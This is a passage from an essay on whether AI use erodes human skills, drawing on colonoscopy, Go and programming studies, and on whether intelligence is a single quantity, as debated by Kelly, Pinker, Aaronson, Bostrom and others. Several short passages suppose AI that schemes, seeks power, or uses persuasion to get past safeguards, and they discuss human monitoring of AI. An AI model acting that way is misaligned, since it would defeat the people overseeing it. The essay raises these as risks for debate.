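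The study was not a randomised trial, and Zhou warns that the two groups of patients may have differed in unrecorded ways. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have these growths, but that should have raised detection rather than lowered it. A heavier workload could better explain the fall, because the clinics' total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) also urged caution about blaming AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skills in this way.

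A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill among 13 Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after using AI. Inexperienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the last figure was no better than the first. Experienced doctors' results hardly changed. However, three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final stage, so the study could have missed a moderate gain or loss.

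*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared only six doctors, but found that those who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained without it. Overall, the evidence that using AI erodes doctors' colonoscopy skills is weak.

Go players may have learned from machines far better than they are. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, using a strong program to judge their quality. Play improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared, and players made more moves that nobody had tried before. Professionals can't consult a program during a match, so the improvement was in their own play.

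The players may have memorised some of the program's moves without understanding them, and the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from this. Memorisation probably doesn't explain all of it, since a game of Go soon reaches a position that nobody has seen before. Professionals also study the programs' moves between matches and then have to play without help, unlike students who use a chatbot to finish their homework.

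### Hints or answers?

How people use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 4 points lower out of 27, and was not significantly faster at the tasks on average, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

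Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
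| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people who ask for explanations may be keener to learn in the first place. But the table suggests that having AI write code need not prevent learning. The two people with the highest average had AI write the code, then made sure they understood it. They took less than five minutes longer than the people who handed over all the work.

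Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with fractions. People who said they had mainly asked AI for answers later got 65% right, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for those who had never had access to AI. Those who had access but chose not to use it got 89%, which probably reflects differences between the people more than an effect of AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), by Wu, Belem and Fu, addressed part of this problem by changing the cost of asking for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when help cost less, and those who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more.

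Instructing a chatbot to act as a teacher isn't always enough to help students learn. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared three designs for learning to program. Students scored 68% on average with a specially designed learning system, 61.5% with an ordinary chatbot and 49.8% with a chatbot set up as a teacher, although scores varied widely within each group. Students can write programs that pass the tests without having learned the intended method, and the differences in understanding were larger than those in scores. Among programs that earned marks in the final test, 68% of those by students who used the special system showed mastery of the method, compared with 45% for the ordinary chatbot and 32% for the chatbot set up as a teacher.

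More intelligent AI isn't necessarily a better teacher. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between students who used ChatGPT-3.5 and those who used the more capable ChatGPT-4. Students may rarely have needed the extra ability, since the older model already had enough knowledge to help them. It could also write good hints. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, found that those who received ChatGPT's help with mathematics improved by 17%, compared with less than 2% for those without help.

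Tests without AI can give people a reason to keep practising. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website that does not enforce any limit on AI. Among most users, those whose practice records suggested heavier use of AI improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users who also competed in major contests that forbid AI. The study suggests that such contests may select people who already use AI well, so they may not help everyone else use it better.

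### Does it matter if the tool is always there?

One could reply that lost skills don't matter if people always have the tool. Few people can still calculate a square root by hand, and hardly anyone is worse off for it. On the extended mind view, testing people without their AI may even be unfair, like testing Otto without his notebook.

This is a good reply when the tool is reliable and people rarely have to work without it. Colonoscopy gives a rough idea of how often the tool has to be available. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found growths in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't, a gain of 8 percentage points. Suppose using AI also lowers the same doctors' unassisted detection rate by 6 points, as the Polish study might suggest. Patients would still be better off on average if AI were available for more than 43% of colonoscopies. But if the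 36.7% already includes that loss, the true gain from using AI would be only 2 points, and it would have to be available for more than 75% of colonoscopies.

Otto also owns his notebook, and a calculator bought in 1990 still works as it did then. A company can change its chatbot overnight, raise the price or withdraw it, and a person who has lost the skill to work without it cannot easily refuse the new terms.

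Supervision is a more serious problem. Someone has to notice when AI is wrong, and in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who had used AI did worse than those who hadn't, with the largest gap in finding errors in code. Pachocki and Kaplan both want people to remain able to monitor AI as it becomes more capable. That will be difficult if those people learned their profession by copying AI's answers. Other AI systems could do some of the checking, but people would have to decide whether to trust those systems.

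Not everyone needs to be a supervisor, just as most people who fly don't need to know how to land a plane. A society could train a small number of experts without AI and let everyone else rely on it. That might work well, but most people would get better answers without becoming better thinkers. Some would be happy with that. Others learn mathematics or a language partly to be able to do it themselves, and for them an AI that does it perfectly is no substitute.

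## Which claims need intelligence to be one quantity?

Claims that AI will make people smarter, or become smarter than people, seem to assume a scale of intelligence. Critics of superintelligence often attack that scale, and the evidence from tests of people and AI gives them some support. But if intelligence isn't one quantity, that undermines only the claims that need it to be one, such as "10,000 times smarter", and not a warning that AI could hack and scheme better than any human organisation.

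### The case against a single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, argued in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his website The Technium, he points out that nobody can arrange a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla in order of intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person, but its other abilities are dim compared with ours. Kelly has four more objections:

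- Human minds are specialised, and AI will be too, because a system that does everything cannot match specialists at each task.
- Thinking like a person may require something like human tissue. A computer could imitate it in theory, but perhaps not at a useful speed or cost.
- No other physical quantity seems to be infinite, so intelligence probably has a limit, which could be close to the human level.
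- Progress takes experiments as well as thought. Kelly calls the belief that thought is enough "thinkism".

"Meaningless" is too strong, because one mind can still be better than another in every dimension, just as a wardrobe is bigger than a shoebox in height, width and depth. Kelly has good evidence that some pairs of minds can't be ranked, but this doesn't mean that no pair can be.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a more careful case in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in environments. They argue that there are so many possible goals and environments that any way of weighting them is arbitrary. If one formula rates a system's intelligence at 3.56, another, about equally plausible formula will give a very different result.

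Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it can combine superhuman insight with surprising errors, even within one field. For example, engineers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier consistently mislabels it. Some critics conclude that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people lack intelligence. They are equally sceptical of treating good results, such as a high IQ score, as proof of intelligence.

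The argument is stronger for comparing language models with people, who tend to find different kinds of task easy, than for comparing the models with each other, because the models' scores are strongly correlated.

The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts that g is useful for comparing people but denies that anyone can extrapolate it to machines. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, he argues that if superintelligence just meant a very high IQ, it would have existed since the 1970s, when simple programs could already remember digits and match symbols far better than people. Those programs did not help cure cancer. Pinker thinks "superintelligence" is like "superpower", a word that covers flight, X-ray vision and great strength even though no single mechanism could produce them all.

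In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), Aaronson imagined a machine that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given what physicists knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Pinker replied that Einstein was "no Einstein" in many areas, including world affairs, and that a thousandfold speed-up hardly helps when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. Aaronson answered that the machine would already have Einstein's talent for finding short cuts through those theories.

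Aaronson is right about the short cuts, and his example shows that one can recognise a superhuman thinker without first defining general intelligence. But a very fast physicist isn't an intellect that exceeds people in virtually all domains. Aaronson comes closer to that by adding thousands of sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself.

### Does the word change its meaning?

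Another objection is that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses "intelligence" in three senses and needs a different one at each stage of its argument:

| Step in the argument | What "intelligence" has to mean |
|---|---|
| AI improves itself explosively | A single quantity that speeds up its own growth |
| AI acquires many powers, from hacking to persuasion | The ability to do nearly every mental task that people can do |
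| AI may pursue an absurd goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips | Skill at prediction and planning, and little else |

This objection seems too optimistic in assuming that a mind with every human ability would probably abandon the paperclips because it could reflect on its goals. People can know moral philosophy deeply and still want terrible things, and reflecting on a goal doesn't guarantee giving it up. A system with every human ability could also plan, so the last two rows of the table are compatible. The gap between a wide range of abilities and a single growing quantity is a more serious problem for Bostrom.

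Some people would prefer to drop the word "superintelligence". They argue that a machine with more speed and memory, whose copies share what they learn, has better equipment but not a higher kind of intelligence. On this view, people could understand anything the machine produced, given enough time.

But people may not have enough time. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 23 years to finish a billion-word proof. Bostrom counts great speed as a form of superintelligence, so the disagreement is partly about what to call it. The name doesn't make the machines safer, since a fast system with a badly chosen goal can do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

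### Two pictures of intelligence

In a 2017 essay, now in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel traces the dispute to two pictures of intelligence. They resemble the realist and pluralist views that Oldenburg and colleagues describe. The "deistic" picture puts everything on a line from rocks, through mice and Einstein, to an AI that knows nearly everything. In the "evolutionary" picture, each intelligence is adapted to a small subset of possible problems, and getting better at some problems means getting worse at others.

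Hoel favours the evolutionary picture. He compares superintelligence to an organism that tolerates more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents and hunts better than a pack of orcas. One can describe such a creature, but he thinks nothing could produce it. He relies more on this general idea of trade-offs than on the no-free-lunch theorems.

One of his readers objected that trade-offs have not stopped people from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. The reader meant that designers have to give up one strength for another only when a design is near the limit of what is possible. Phone makers today have to trade battery life against weight, but modern phones are lighter and last longer than the first handheld mobile phone on sale, which weighed about 800 grams and allowed only about half an hour of talking.

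Language models still seem to be far from any such limit. In all four comparisons of earlier and later models on Humanity's First Exam, the later model was better at both mathematics and vision. Hoel has since acknowledged that a single AI system can now do well at many tasks. He expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. He may well be right at some level, but his argument gives no reason to think that level is close to the human one.

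Kelly makes a similar argument about physical machines. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything. Aaronson answers this kind of argument by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about the modern computer and asks why anyone would want one device for talking to friends, playing music and doing difficult calculations.

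There is also an obvious reason to build general AI. AI Impacts (2022) argues that AI able to do most human work better or more cheaply would be very valuable. Kelly's comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds, because separate machines took over most heavy labour even though no single machine could do all of it.

### A warning without a scale

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the book's website, they agree with the critics that intelligence is not a simple scalar, a quantity that a single number can express, and accept that more intelligence may not always bring more power. They say their argument doesn't depend on either assumption. Humans are far ahead of chimpanzees even though animal intelligence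 isn't a single quantity.

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is even better than those who make it suggest, because humans may not beat chimpanzees at every mental task. In 2007, researchers in Kyoto reported that a young chimpanzee was better than university students at remembering where numerals had flashed up on a screen, though people who later practised the task did about as well. Whichever species is better at this task, language, long-term planning and large-scale cooperation were enough to make chimpanzees' fate depend on human decisions.

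In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares replace the single quantity with two kinds of work. Prediction means anticipating what will happen, and steering means bringing about a chosen outcome. The stock market predicts share prices better than nearly anyone, and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate, although their internal workings have almost nothing in common. Skilled predictors tend to agree with each other, but two generals may steer towards opposite results even if both are skilled.

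Some argue that there is essentially one good way to score predictions, the logarithmic rule that the pretraining loss also uses. Even if the rule is objective, it doesn't produce a single ranking of predictors, because the ranking depends on which questions someone chooses. Suppose Ann gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on weather questions and 0.5 on election questions, while Ben gives it 0.6 and 0.8. Whoever has the higher product of these probabilities scores better. With one question of each kind, Ben wins by 0.48 to 0.45. With two weather questions and one election question, Ann wins by 0.405 to 0.288.

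### Is it enough to win at every task?

Aaronson thinks we can regard planes and phones as "mere tools" only because people can still do many things that these machines can't. He asks Pinker what will happen when devices can do everything important much better than people. We could then rank the devices above people without a common scale of intelligence, although someone would have to decide which abilities are important.

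*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues that people overestimate how general their intelligence is because they are specialised and cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper responds that people have so little of each that they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

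This dispute matters less for dominance than one might expect, because a list can contain the tasks that people care about. But the paper leaves open whether economic value, social agreement or something else should determine which tasks are important, and different standards would give different lists. A list based on wages would leave out comforting one's own dying mother, because nobody is paid to do it, although most people would consider it more important than filing tax returns.

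Whoever writes the list can also influence the result. A company could leave out tasks at which its model fails in order to announce superintelligence, or add more such tasks to avoid regulation. An independent body could set the list in advance, but it would still have to choose between standards.

Even a few exceptions can matter a lot. Suppose the list has 1,000 tasks and a machine beats the best people at 990 of them. If each job consists of 50 tasks chosen at random from the list, about 40% of jobs will include at least one task that people still do better. Employers would probably reorganise the work so that fewer people did those ten tasks, but they would still need some people unless they accepted worse results.

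In other cases the exceptions hardly matter. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as brains and AI systems work differently. If so, AI may never dominate people on a complete list of abilities. But if a machine beat everyone at science, strategy and engineering, people who feared it would not be reassured that a good clown was still better at making toddlers laugh.

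### A few abilities may be enough

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) requires much less than dominance. He considers AI that outperforms the best people at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. Many smaller systems could together provide these abilities. He focuses on AI that can also make plans and understands how gaining power would affect those plans.

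This makes the warning easier to test, because an evaluator can measure skill at hacking without deciding how to weigh it against skill at poetry. Evaluators still have to judge which abilities bring power, and Carlsmith notes that this can change dramatically with technology and society. For example, skill with horses helped armies win wars for centuries but has little military use now.

A weakness matters most when a plan depends on the ability that is weak. A system that could break into any computer but lost track of its plan every evening would be much easier to stop than one that also had a good memory. The forgetful system might get round the problem by keeping notes, so evaluators would need to test combinations of abilities as well as each one separately.

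Pinker also thinks about danger in terms of particular abilities, but he is less worried. He thinks the real dangers are specific, such as systems that put people out of work or deceive them, and that each needs its own remedy, as fires and drownings do. This is sensible advice for many harms, but it works less well for a system that combines several abilities, because such a system might use persuasion to get past a safeguard against hacking.

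A few abilities can also bring great benefits. AlphaFold, for example, helps biologists although it can do only one kind of work. But a cure has to pass every stage from first idea to patient, whereas an attacker can choose whichever method suits the AI's strengths. Superiority in a few domains therefore supports the warnings more than it supports the larger promises.

### What each claim requires

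| Claim | Does it need one quantity? | What else does it need? |
|---|---|---|
| "Better than people at every listed task" | No | An agreed list and a ranking on each task |
| "10,000 times smarter" | Yes | A true zero and equal units |
| "A limit on how much smarter" | Yes, unless each ability has its own limit | A measure that works for both people and AI |
| "An intelligence explosion" | No | An ability that helps to increase itself, and gains that spread to other abilities |
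| "Solves any problem" | No | A solution to every problem, with nothing but a lack of thinking in the way |
| "Makes everyone smarter" | Only if "smarter" means more general intelligence | Evidence about each person, including how well they think without AI |

People can test the claim that AI is "better than people at every listed task" one task at a time, but how impressive the claim is depends on which tasks are listed.

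The claim that something is "10,000 times smarter" requires a ratio scale, which no accepted measure of intelligence provides. Aaronson's example of an Einstein who thinks a thousand times faster avoids this problem because the number describes only speed.

*Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reports that a "limit on how much smarter" AI can get was a major topic at an October 2026 conference of AI executives, officials and non-profit leaders. Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki as hoping that a measure based on perplexity could become "a shared benchmark for general intelligence". That wording assumes a single quantity, but regulators could set separate limits for hacking, persuasion and other dangerous abilities, and stop any model that exceeded one of them. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) would give at least as much attention to how much AI contributes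 to developing new models, and to whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless minds have a linear order. But Chalmers described an intelligence explosion that would not require general intelligence, because programming ability alone could be used to create better programmers. He thought the ability to do science was more likely to improve with programming ability than the ability to be happy was, though better programmers might still build happier systems.

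The claim that superintelligence "solves any problem" would be false even if intelligence were one quantity and a machine had an enormous amount of it. Some problems have no solution, and others need data that nobody has collected. Kelly thinks, for example, that no mind could fully explain ageing just by reading the existing research.

"Makes everyone smarter" doesn't require a scale for comparing people, because each person can be compared with their own past performance. But the claim is true only if every person improves, and a higher average doesn't show that. If 60% of people gained 15 points on a reasoning test and the other 40% lost 10, the average would still rise by 5 points.
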